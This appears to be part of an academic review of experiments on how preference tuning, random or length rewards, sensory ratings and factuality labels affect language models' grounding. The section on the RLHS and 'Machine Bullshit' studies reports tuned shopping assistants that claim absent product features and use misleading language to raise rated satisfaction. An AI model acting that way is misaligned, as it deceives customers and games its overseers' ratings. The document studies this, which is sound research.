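Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, welcome language models as a tool for separating what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. Finished chat models separate the two less cleanly, because people's judgments may have shaped the models after they learned from text. Qiu (2025) concludes, contrary to Xu, Peng and colleagues, that human-like concepts can emerge purely from language prediction. Only results from base models could show that language prediction alone is enough.

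Outside researchers can't run the comparisons on closed models that were most useful with open ones. They can't give the base version a good prompt, check how it ranks the tuned model's words, tune it on a control signal, or test a copy after each stage. Often they can't read the probabilities of possible answers either, so they have to estimate them by asking the same question many times. Plečko and colleagues rejected this method because it would take too many queries, since 100 repetitions per question would still leave an uncertainty of about 0.1 in each probability.

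A model with published parameters can't always be compared before and after tuning. Microsoft released the tuned version of Phi-4 but withheld the base version because of safety concerns, so Plečko and colleagues had to leave it out of their comparison. Comparing an older closed model with its successor doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the two usually also differ in training text and size. A developer could still test its own base model privately and publish the scores and the prompts.

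## Training experiments that remove or replace the human signal

Researchers who run the tuning themselves can keep the model, the prompts and the answers the same and change only where the judgments come from. This avoids the main weakness of comparing versions of released models, which differ by every change their developers made.

### One model, five signals

The full design uses five copies of one instruction-tuned model. Three train on the same pairs of answers for the same number of steps, but with different labels: the raters' actual choices, the same choices shuffled at random among the pairs, or choices made by a language model that has learned only from text. The fourth gets a reward for length, with the same prompts and amount of training. The fifth gets no preference tuning.

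| Comparison | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| Human labels − no preference stage | The whole effect of the stage, including anything that further training would do with any labels |
| Shuffled labels − no preference stage | The effect of further training when the labels carry no information |
| Human labels − shuffled labels | Everything the raters' choices convey, including their taste in style |
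| Human labels − reward for length | What the choices convey beyond a liking for long answers |
| Human labels − AI labels | What people add to the judgment of a model trained only on text |

A pure reward for length is a crude control because it can push toward long answers much harder than raters do. Partially shuffling the labels matches raters' preference for length more closely. For example, if raters preferred the longer answer in 70 of the 100 pairs where it was about 50 tokens longer, researchers can pick 70 of those pairs at random, label the longer answer the winner in them, and label the shorter answer the winner in the other 30. They do the same for every other difference in length. The new labels keep the raters' preference for length but no longer depend on anything else in the answers.

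Equal amounts of training also don't guarantee equal amounts of change. Shuffled labels push the model in conflicting directions, so it may stay close to its starting point while the copy trained on human labels moves far from it. If the copy with human labels loses some ability, the cause could be how far it moved, regardless of what the raters preferred. Researchers can check this by saving each copy at intervals and comparing versions that are equally far from the start, measuring distance with the same divergence that RLHF uses in its penalty.

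AI labels are the hardest of these signals to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe the probability that a model prefers an answer as a proxy for the probability that a person does. But developers may have tuned the labeling model on human ratings, in which case its labels reflect the judgments of those earlier raters. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60 on a factual test after tuning on shuffled labels, 74 with AI labels and 75 with human labels. The one-point gap between AI and human labels could mean either that text already contained nearly everything the raters knew or that the labeling model had learned it from earlier raters.

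Using a base model to produce the labels, as in the coherence method for reward models, reduces this problem. A labeling model much larger than the model being tuned also passes on things it learned from text that the smaller model couldn't learn itself.

### AI labels in place of human ones

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels on the same pairs of answers. They tuned the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, to summarize Reddit posts, give helpful answers and avoid harmful ones. For each task they trained one reward model on people's choices and another on the choices of the largest PaLM 2. People then compared the finished models:

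| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to no preference stage | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to no preference stage | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

The differences between human and AI labels in this table are not statistically significant. On the third task, people judged 64% of answers harmless without a preference stage, 76% with human labels and 88% with AI labels. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve on human labels alone, although Lee and colleagues think other ways of combining them might help.

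The labeling model had been through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning, so it is a better control than a finished chatbot. Lee and colleagues chose its prompt by how well the resulting labels matched people's, but this probably made little difference, since the labels matched on 76.1% of summary pairs with a plain prompt and 78.0% with the best one.

More surprisingly, a much worse labeling model did nearly as well. When the smallest PaLM 2 supplied the labels for summaries, people preferred the result to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for labels from the largest. Yet the small model agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. By the formula for noisy labels, a label with that rate of agreement carries about 0.05 bits about a rater's choice, while one that agrees 78% of the time carries about 0.24 bits. These labels were probabilities and could carry somewhat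 more. Still, a fivefold difference in information had little effect on the win rate. In another test, labels that agreed better with people's produced a significantly better model, so label quality matters to some extent.

These results all measure people's overall preferences, so they don't show whether the two kinds of label taught the model equally much about facts. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model tuned on human labels sometimes invented plausible details when the other model did not, such as that a post's writer was 20 years old. To check, they had people rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference. But with 70 comparisons, even a 60–40 split would not be significant. There was also no copy tuned on shuffled labels, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the labels being informative.

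### Length as the only reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens in an answer:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length $L$. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64 and one of 200 scores 0.72. The researchers used this reward to tune models based on Llama 7B, and compared them with models tuned with ordinary reward models for three datasets. The labels in WebGPT came from people who compared answers to open-ended questions, those in Stack from upvotes on technical answers, and those in RLCD from a language model that had been told which kind of answer to write.

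The figures are the percentage of comparisons each won against the starting model:

| Dataset | Ordinary reward model | Reward for length | Longest of 8 untuned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The gain over the length control is therefore 2 points on WebGPT and −1 on each of the others. With 500 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Language models imitating human annotators judged the comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may themselves favor long answers.

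In the WebGPT experiment, the reward for length must have changed something besides length, so the result does not show that the human labels taught the model only to write more. Answers tuned for length averaged 118 tokens, only 18 more than the starting model's, while the longest of eight untuned answers averaged 141 tokens and won less often than the tuned answers. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53% of comparisons. They suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, to which the starting model assigns low probability, so the model reaches the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, a reward for length also draws out content that the model learned from text, and subtracting the reward's effect removes more than style.

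The reward model scores agree with the win rates. On WebGPT, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained among answers of similar length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT reward model predicted 61.5% of raters' choices, but only 52.6% after training on data balanced for length, which is barely better than chance. Stack may have kept more of its improvement because technical questions depend more on content, or because its starting answers were already close to the length limit.

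This doesn't hold for all preference data. When Lee and colleagues corrected for length, models trained on either human or AI labels still beat the starting model. But on another dataset of human preferences, neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement after they made that correction.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested the effect of uninformative rewards on mathematics. They replaced an answer key, not human ratings. Their training method, GRPO, has a model write several answers to each problem and then makes those with above-average rewards more probable. They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba specialized for mathematics, and measured accuracy on the MATH-500 test:

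| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that was the model's most common one | +24.1 points |
| A coin flip | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 points |

Training with the answer key raised the score by 7.7 points more than training with random rewards did. In a before-and-after comparison, the full 29.1-point gain would be attributed to the answer key. The correction for random rewards applies only to this model and test. The same random and wrong rewards gave Llama 3 and OLMo 2 little or no improvement, and sometimes made them worse.

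Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference to a habit from pre-training. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, though it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with uninformative rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, for an overall accuracy of 49.4%. If those two rates had stayed the same, writing code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, so at least one of the two kinds of answer must also have become more accurate.

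Random rewards could strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how much it rewards a change in a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 is rewarded only up to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit holds back increases for rare tokens and not for common ones. This leaves a small net push toward what the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and instead attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, summarizes that paper's objection as saying the effect is too small to matter.

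Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when the Qwen model was trained on newly generated calculations, correct rewards improved it steadily, while random and wrong ones gave unstable results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards shift the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The results of Shao and colleagues also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ends, the rewards other than the answer key changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

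But memorized test questions can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because those that Mao and colleagues found in OLMo 2 were on synthetic problems. These gains also depended on the stage of pre-training. A later version gained more than an earlier one even when both trained on answers that the earlier one had written (4.5 points on average, against 0.6). Two other versions both solved 3.5% of the problems at first, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. A model's score before tuning is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to tuning.

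*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts and models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of task, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen. Prompts can distort the starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompts, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues'. If an awkward prompt lowers a model's score before training, some of the gain only makes up for the prompt.

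Shuffled human labels might behave differently from the random rewards in these experiments. GRPO with random rewards draws a new random reward for every answer, but RLHF first trains a reward model on the shuffled labels. With limited data, that reward model will find accidental patterns, such as a slight advantage for answers with lists, and will then reward them consistently. Different shuffles could help or hurt a model, so researchers would need to average over several.

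### Fewer checks on what the other person means

In some experiments, preference tuning reduced grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied communicative grounding in conversations about emotional support, language teaching and charity donations. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point, had it write the next message, and compared this with what the person had written. They used GPT-4 to identify three kinds of act in the messages: questions that clear up a possible misunderstanding, follow-up questions, and acknowledgments such as "I see".

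In the conversations about emotional support, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. People asked for clarification in 3.1% of turns, and GPT-3.5 never did.

To find out where this gap comes from, Shaikh and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B in two stages, first on instructions and then with DPO on UltraFeedback's AI preferences. They saved ten copies during each stage. Agreement with people on when to use each act showed no trend during instruction tuning, but fell during DPO. In the table, agreement is 0 at chance level and 100 if the model uses an act at exactly the same points as people do:

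| Act | Share of turns, before → after DPO | People's share | Agreement, before → after DPO | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 20.0% → 16.0% | 27.9% | 18.5 → 15.3 | 36.4 |
| Acknowledgment | 12.1% → 19.1% | 12.9% | 26.9 → 19.3 | 30.1 |
| Clarifying question | 0.5% → 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.4 → 9.8 | 48.5 |

The paper's summary refers to a reduction in these acts, but DPO made two of the three more common in this model. The model's agreement with people about when to use them fell, but this is less certain than it looks, because the margins of error are 8 points or more and the trend comes from ten successive copies of the model from a single training run, each of which inherits the changes of the one before. Shaikh and colleagues also started DPO from the instruction-tuned copy with the highest agreement. Some of that copy's lead was probably luck, which would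 make a later decline more likely regardless of the labels.

The evidence from human ratings is somewhat clearer. Shaikh and colleagues also tested models based on Llama 7B that other researchers had tuned on a mixture of three human preference datasets. Compared with instruction tuning alone, reinforcement learning reduced the frequency of the acts by 7.0% and agreement by 39.0%, while DPO reduced them by 12.1% and 42.5%.

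Raters may cause this by judging one answer at a time. If someone writes that her friends are upset with her, asking why could lead to much better advice in the next message, but a rater who never sees that message may prefer an answer that gives advice immediately. UltraFeedback's AI labels show such a preference, with questions in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. A preference for long, complete answers could have the same effect without any dislike of questions. The partial shuffle would separate these explanations, because its labels keep only the preference for length.

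Prompting can restore some of what is missing. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge feelings, follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of turns, far more than people ask, and agreement on them rose from 12.5 to 26.4. Agreement on the other two acts did not improve, so the instruction made the model ask more often but did not make it better at judging when to ask for clarification.

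### Claims that ignore the facts

Tuning can also weaken the link between a model's claims and the facts it is given. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to advise customers in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers call the procedure RLHF, but a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the customer and the rater. As the rater, it chose between two conversations based on how satisfied the customer was at the end, before the product arrived.

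During this tuning, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The average score ended below zero. They then repeated the tuning with one change: the simulated customer found out whether the product had the feature before the rating. This time, both satisfaction and value rose.

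This is a training version of the comparison between raters with and without evidence. The same model provided the ratings in both cases, so the damage came from what the rater could not see, not from preference tuning itself. The damage also extended beyond shopping, since the models tuned on immediate ratings did worse on general tests of truthfulness and hallucination than both their starting versions and the models tuned on later ratings.

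In a follow-up study, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how closely the assistant's claims followed the product table. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. They varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Feature in the product table | Assistant claims it is present, before → after tuning | Assistant reports the table correctly, before → after |
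|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Averaged over the three cases, correct reports fell from 71% to 44%. But a model can make more false claims either because it distinguishes the cases less well or because it says yes more readily. Research on perception separates the two with a measure called $d'$:

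$$d'=z(\text{yes when present})-z(\text{yes when absent})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that says yes equally often in both cases has a $d'$ of 0. For Llama 3 8B, $d'$ fell from 2.3 to 1.5, and for Llama 2 7B, it fell from 1.6 to 1.0. Both models therefore lost about a third of their ability to distinguish the two cases in their claims. The rest of the change was a greater tendency to say yes.

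Liang and colleagues argue that the models still had the right information but stopped reporting it. They measured a model's belief as the probability it gave each answer to multiple-choice questions about the product. Their "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between that belief and what the assistant told the customer, rose by 0.285 after tuning.

This index can also rise because a model says yes more readily. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature is present whenever its belief is above 0.5, which gives an index of 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although the belief still completely determines the claim. The fall in $d'$ is better evidence that the claims became less sensitive to the facts.

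It would count against Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from post-training if a model kept its information about the world but that information lost influence on its answers. This result resembles that pattern, but it doesn't refute the argument, which requires raters who reward accuracy, because this rater could not check accuracy. The facts were also in the prompt, so the experiment measures whether a model reports information it has just received, which is closest to epistemic grounding. The multiple-choice answers are themselves outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's internal states.

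*Machine Bullshit* also reports on four kinds of misleading language, such as vague qualifiers and true statements that leave out an important drawback. All four became more common after tuning, by 27 to 58% in the shop and by much less on two other sets of prompts. These figures are less reliable than those about product features, because another language model identified the misleading language and people barely agreed with each other about it.

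### Applying these results to grounding

None of these experiments includes the full set of signals, and most of them measured something other than grounding.

| Study | Signals compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Human labels, AI labels, no preference stage | People's preferences and judgments of harmlessness |
| Singhal and colleagues | Human or other preference labels, length, no preference stage | Preferences of simulated annotators |
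| Shao and colleagues | Correct, wrong, random and format rewards | Accuracy in mathematics |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Human or AI preferences, instruction tuning alone | Communicative grounding |
| Liang and colleagues | AI ratings before or after the outcome, no preference stage | Value of purchases; agreement between claims and facts in the prompt |

Grounding experiments also need controls, since random rewards raised a mathematics score by 21 points. The effect sizes don't transfer to grounding, because random rewards had opposite effects on different models, and tuning would have less existing ability to draw out on a test of facts the model has never seen than it did on MATH-500.

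Lee and colleagues' result suggests that human labels add nothing to AI labels, at least for summaries of Reddit posts, where almost everything a rater needs is in the post itself. The reward models may have learned mostly what the two kinds of label had in common, such as a preference for clear and complete summaries. Human and AI labels could still differ greatly on questions where people know something that text doesn't contain, which these summaries rarely test.

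## Training on human ratings of sensory experience and of truth

A preference label records which answer a rater liked better, so it reflects her knowledge of the world only indirectly. Developers can also train a model on people's direct judgments about the world, such as how strongly they smell coffee or whether a biography gives the right birthplace.

### Ratings of the senses

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o mini on ratings of how strongly people experience things through each sense and part of the body. They wanted to narrow the gap that Xu, Peng and colleagues had found between people's and models' sensory and motor ratings.

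The English ratings come from the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, in which people rated words from 0 to 5 on six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and on actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands or the mouth. A Dutch collection covers only the six senses. Wu and colleagues chose 3,930 pairs of English and Dutch words that are reliable translations of each other, and used 2,358 for training and 1,572 for testing. Each training example paired a question about one rating, such as how strongly people experience an apple by seeing it, with the human rating as the answer. One copy of the model trained on 25,938 English examples and another on 14,148 Dutch ones. A third copy trained on 800 multiple-choice questions about the senses.

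To score a copy, the researchers had it produce all 11 ratings for each test word and calculated how much the ratings of every two words differed. They did the same with the human ratings, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of differences across about 1.2 million pairs of words. A score of 1 means that the model's ratings and the human ratings put the pairs in the same order of similarity, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

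| Test | Before training | After English ratings | After Dutch ratings | After multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 features, English words | 0.192 | 0.724 | 0.577 | – |
| Six senses, Dutch words | 0.125 | 0.641 | 0.721 | – |
| Five kinds of action, English words | 0.105 | – | 0.345 | 0.140 |

The researchers also correlated the model's ratings with people's for each feature. Before training, the correlation was lowest for sight, at −0.08. Training on English ratings raised seven of the 11 correlations above 0.8, including touch, which rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56, and smell also gained relatively little. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because people rate most words below 1 for taste and smell, which leaves few differences to learn from.

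Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for touch to 0.77 and the score for actions with the hand or arm to 0.68, although the Dutch data contains no ratings of actions. The size of the second gain is unclear because the paper gives the starting score as 0.51 in one place and 0.14 in another.

The copy trained on multiple-choice questions reached only 0.53 on touch, and on five of the 11 features it did no better than the original model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training task has to match the ability it is meant to improve. But this copy also had about 1/32 as many examples as the copy trained on English ratings, so the question format may not be the only reason for its weaker results.

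### What the model had already learned

Wu and colleagues call GPT-4o mini their base model, but it was a finished chat model. OpenAI says it used techniques such as RLHF in post-training to make the model's answers more accurate and reliable. The low starting scores therefore suggest that ordinary tuning had not taught the model to report how people experience things. Preference labels might still be able to teach this, since OpenAI's raters may rarely have judged answers on the subject.

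The starting scores may also understate what the model had learned. A correlation of −0.08 on sight means that its ratings didn't distinguish things people see from things they don't, but a model that can describe what a lion looks like probably knows the difference. The prompts contained no solved examples, and adding a few, as Lin and colleagues did for base models, would show whether the model had mainly misunderstood the rating task.

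The results on the test words are better evidence that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge, because it didn't train on ratings of those words or of their translations. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "shouter" similar ratings on every feature before training. After training on English ratings, it rated the word high for hearing and for actions with the mouth, as people do. Ratings of other words can teach a model that loud things score high on hearing, but not that shouters are loud. The model must have learned that earlier, presumably from text, which may even have included the Lancaster ratings, public since 2020. The new training mostly taught the model how to turn knowledge about a word into 11 numbers.

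Wu and colleagues interpret the change as a deeper reorganization of the model's concepts. They measured how far the model's 11 ratings of each word were from people's, and their average scores imply that the typical error per rating fell from about 1.6 points to about 0.4. They also ranked the words by accuracy before and after training on English ratings. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.047, so how accurately the model rated a word before training was almost unrelated to how accurately it rated that word afterward. They infer that training corrected the largest errors most.

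That pattern would appear whatever the mechanism. If the errors that remain after training are unrelated to the original ones, the words with the largest original errors must have improved most on average. Just learning to use the scale could also change which words the model rates most accurately. A model that answers 3 to every question, for example, is most accurate on words that people rate near 3, and those words lose their advantage once the model uses the whole scale. Better use of the scale can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the correlations for single features depend only on the order of the words. All of these ratings are answers to prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's internal concepts.

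### A text regularity or a sensory connection

The model's sensorimotor grounding improved a lot when measured by agreement with human ratings, but its training involved no sensory input. The model may just have learned which number follows a question about which word, which is a new regularity in text.

Transfer from Dutch to English shows that this regularity doesn't depend on particular strings of letters. But a model can learn from text alone that "hond" and "dog" occur in similar contexts, and a rule it learns for one will then tend to apply to the other. Transfer from the senses to actions has a similar explanation. People use their hands on many of the things they experience strongly through touch, so a model that treated questions about hands as questions about touch would often be roughly right. Both results are evidence against simple memorization, but a model could produce them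 without any connection to sensation.

A harder test would use things nobody has written about, such as newly mixed scents. People could smell and rate them, but a model given only their names could not, however many ratings of other scents it had trained on. If someone described the scents to the model, it would be relying on that person's sense of smell, which is close to Cojocariu's objection that a model borrows its connection to the world.

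The training more plausibly added referential grounding in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense. The correct smell rating for "coffee" depends on what happens when people smell coffee, so training favors internal states that carry information about this. On their theory, such states could be about human experience even though the model has none of the sensations.

### Labels for truth

Direct human judgments of truth are expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite a study in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, at a cost of about $2,000 for 505 biographies. The paper therefore replaces the human judge with two automatic ones.

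Both judges start from a set of answers that a model wrote to the same prompt, such as a request for a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into individual claims, and the judge scores every claim. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average score is labeled as preferred. DPO then tunes the model on these labels.

One judge is a small model trained for fact-checking, which classifies each claim in an answer as supported or unsupported by Wikipedia. The answer's score is the share of its claims classified as supported.

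The other judge uses only a model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as where Yo-Yo Ma was born, and Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times. If 16 of the answers are "Paris", the claim scores 0.8, the share of the largest group. A claim that he was born in London would also score 0.8, because the score doesn't depend on whether the largest group matches the claim. These labels therefore reward a model for writing about topics on which its answers are consistent.

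Tian and colleagues trained on 296 people and 150 medical conditions, and tested on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, with accuracy as the share of claims that are correct:

| Training | Biographies: correct / false | Accuracy | Medical answers: correct / false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers, no preference stage | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
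| Llama 2 Chat, tuned with RLHF | 19.03 / 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 / 5.50 | 63.6% |
| Labels from model confidence | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |
| Labels checked against Wikipedia | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |

In biographies, both kinds of label removed about three of the five false claims. But the copy tuned on confidence labels also made slightly fewer correct claims, while the copy tuned on Wikipedia labels made almost five more. Confidence labels seem to have taught the model mainly to leave out doubtful claims. With Llama 1, they raised accuracy on biographies from 56.8% to 78.3%, but on medical answers only from 63.0% to 64.2%. Wikipedia labels raised accuracy on medical answers to 70.7%.

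Most of the additional correct claims that Llama 2 generated after training with the Wikipedia labels must have come from what it had learned in pre-training. The people in the test didn't appear in the training prompts, and labels about other people could hardly have taught the model where those in the test were born. The labels changed which claims it generated, much as the sensory ratings changed how GPT-4o mini's answers reflected what it had learned about words.

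The Wikipedia experiment is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's toy case of judges who reward only truth, except that the judge here is automatic, which their argument allows. The content of Wikipedia articles mostly depends on how the world is, so the labels do too. Confidence labels lack this outside standard, so a wrong answer that a model gives consistently is rewarded as much as a correct one. One could test this difference by checking how models tuned on each kind of label handle common misconceptions that the original model consistently repeats.

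Ordinary RLHF did much less for accuracy. Llama 2 Chat made more correct claims and more false claims in biographies than any other version. This comparison isn't controlled, because Meta tuned the chat model on different prompts and for many purposes besides accuracy. When Tian and colleagues tuned Llama 2 Chat further on Wikipedia labels, its accuracy rose from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical answers. RLHF had therefore left some of the model's knowledge unused.

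The accuracy figures come from the same automatic checker that supplied the Wikipedia labels, so a model might have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. To test this, Tian and colleagues had people check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. By these human ratings, tuning raised accuracy from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers. The automatic checker's scores showed a similar gain on biographies but overestimated the gain on medical answers, at 27 points instead of 18.

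Training a model on true labels doesn't always make it more accurate. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that training on questions and answers about facts the pre-trained model had stored well made it considerably more accurate. Training on facts it had stored poorly made it less accurate, and it got questions wrong that it could otherwise have answered. The training answers could all be true, so the harm came from their mismatch with what the model had learned before. This is a problem for using ratings to fill gaps in the text, because the facts people could usefully add are the ones the model has learned poorly from text. The study trained models to produce answers, not to choose between them, so preference labels may have different effects.

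### Small models with a teacher

Feedback should have the most to add when a model has seen little text. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train models on amounts of language closer to what a child hears, limits entrants to 100 million words. In 2025 it opened an interaction track, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). A student model could write text and receive scores, corrections or replies from a larger teacher model, but it had no access to the teacher's parameters or probabilities. The teachers were language models, some already instruction-tuned, so their feedback isn't independent of text.

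The competition's organizers trained an example student model to prefer a teacher's rewrites of its continuations. The student averaged 37.3 on the competition's tests, compared with 36.2 for a model with the same architecture trained only on text. A model with a different architecture reached 43.5 without any feedback. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pre-training on text.

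Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, won the track. Their student wrote stories from a fixed opening, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored them from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward also included a bonus for length:

$$R=\frac{1}{1.4}\left[\frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{9}+0.4\,\frac{L}{100}\right]+r_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_3$ are the teacher's scores, $L$ is the length of the story, capped at 100, and $r_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a term that keeps the student near its starting point. Length can therefore make up as much as 29% of the reward, excluding $r_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

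One student processed 90 million words of text and then another 1 million during this training. The teacher rated its stories above those of a student that had processed 500 million words of text and received no feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues count this as a saving of 410 million words. But the same teacher supplied the reward and judged the improvement, so the student may have learned this teacher's preferences as well as how to tell stories. Feedback also required enough earlier training on text, since a student with only 20 million words still scored close to zero after feedback.

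On tests the teacher had not rewarded, the student trained on 900 million words improved most at tracking which objects are in which box. Its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, where guessing would give 20%. Most other scores barely changed, including those on EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world.

Conversations with children offer a more natural signal. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on 10 million words of talk between children and caregivers, then used DPO to make a child's real reply to a caregiver more probable than a random reply of the same length. The model's accuracy at picking the real reply in new exchanges rose from 64.3% to 68.4%. When Llama 3.2 wrote the preferred replies instead, accuracy reached only 64.9%. The model seems to have learned more from children's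 real replies than from imitations, although the test favored training on real replies because it also used them.

Padovani and colleagues also tried four rewards based on a larger model, such as how similar the student's reply was to the larger model's reply or how the larger model rated it. All four lowered accuracy on the dialogue test. On EWoK, every version of the model scored within a percentage point of the 50% expected from guessing. Even a comparison model trained on more varied text scored only 51.9%, so this test could hardly have detected a small gain in knowledge of the world.

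They also describe two earlier studies that used human feedback. The first rewarded a small model for utterances that a parent would be unlikely to question, based on real requests for clarification. The model produced fewer ungrammatical utterances, but its results on standard grammar tests were mixed or unchanged. The second trained a model on human judgments of story continuations, which didn't immediately improve its scores but made it a better starting point for later training.

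### Communicative success as a reward

A teacher's score still depends on the teacher's opinion of the text. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded a model for getting information across. A speaker model read a passage and summarized it. A listener model with fixed parameters received only the summary and answered a question about the passage. The speaker's reward was the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one. Some versions subtracted a penalty for long or improbable summaries.

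The researchers first checked whether the reward could teach grammar. Scrambling the words of a passage made the listener less accurate, but removing common function words such as "the" lowered its accuracy only a little. They then alternated a speaker's training between ordinary text and the game. The speaker's reward did not rise in any of four runs, and its output soon became nonsense.

A fully pre-trained speaker did learn from the game. Without a length penalty, its summaries grew from about 50% to more than 70% of the passage's length. With a strong penalty, it dropped function words, as in a telegram. Neither version improved on tests of grammar. Training lasted only 240 steps, and Stöpler and colleagues think longer training or other models might do better.

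The reward in this game depends on whether a summary preserves the passage's content, so it would be the same if the passage were false. The researchers avoided images because existing collections mostly pair them with short, concrete descriptions. If the listener had to find an object in a picture, the reward would depend on something outside the text. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the organizers announced that they were closing the separate interaction track, partly because its entries had not outperformed those trained on text alone. But entrants to the main tracks may now use both images and feedback from a teacher, so they could build a game with pictures.

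## Comparing the internals of base and tuned models

Tuning can make a model's answers more accurate by giving it new internal states that track the world, or by making states it already had affect its answers more. Suppose a base model sometimes continues a question about Australia's capital with "Sydney". Tuning could teach it that the capital is Canberra. If the model had already stored that fact, tuning could instead teach it to rely on the fact rather than imitate people who get it wrong. The improved answers would look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the models' internals to tell which change occurred.

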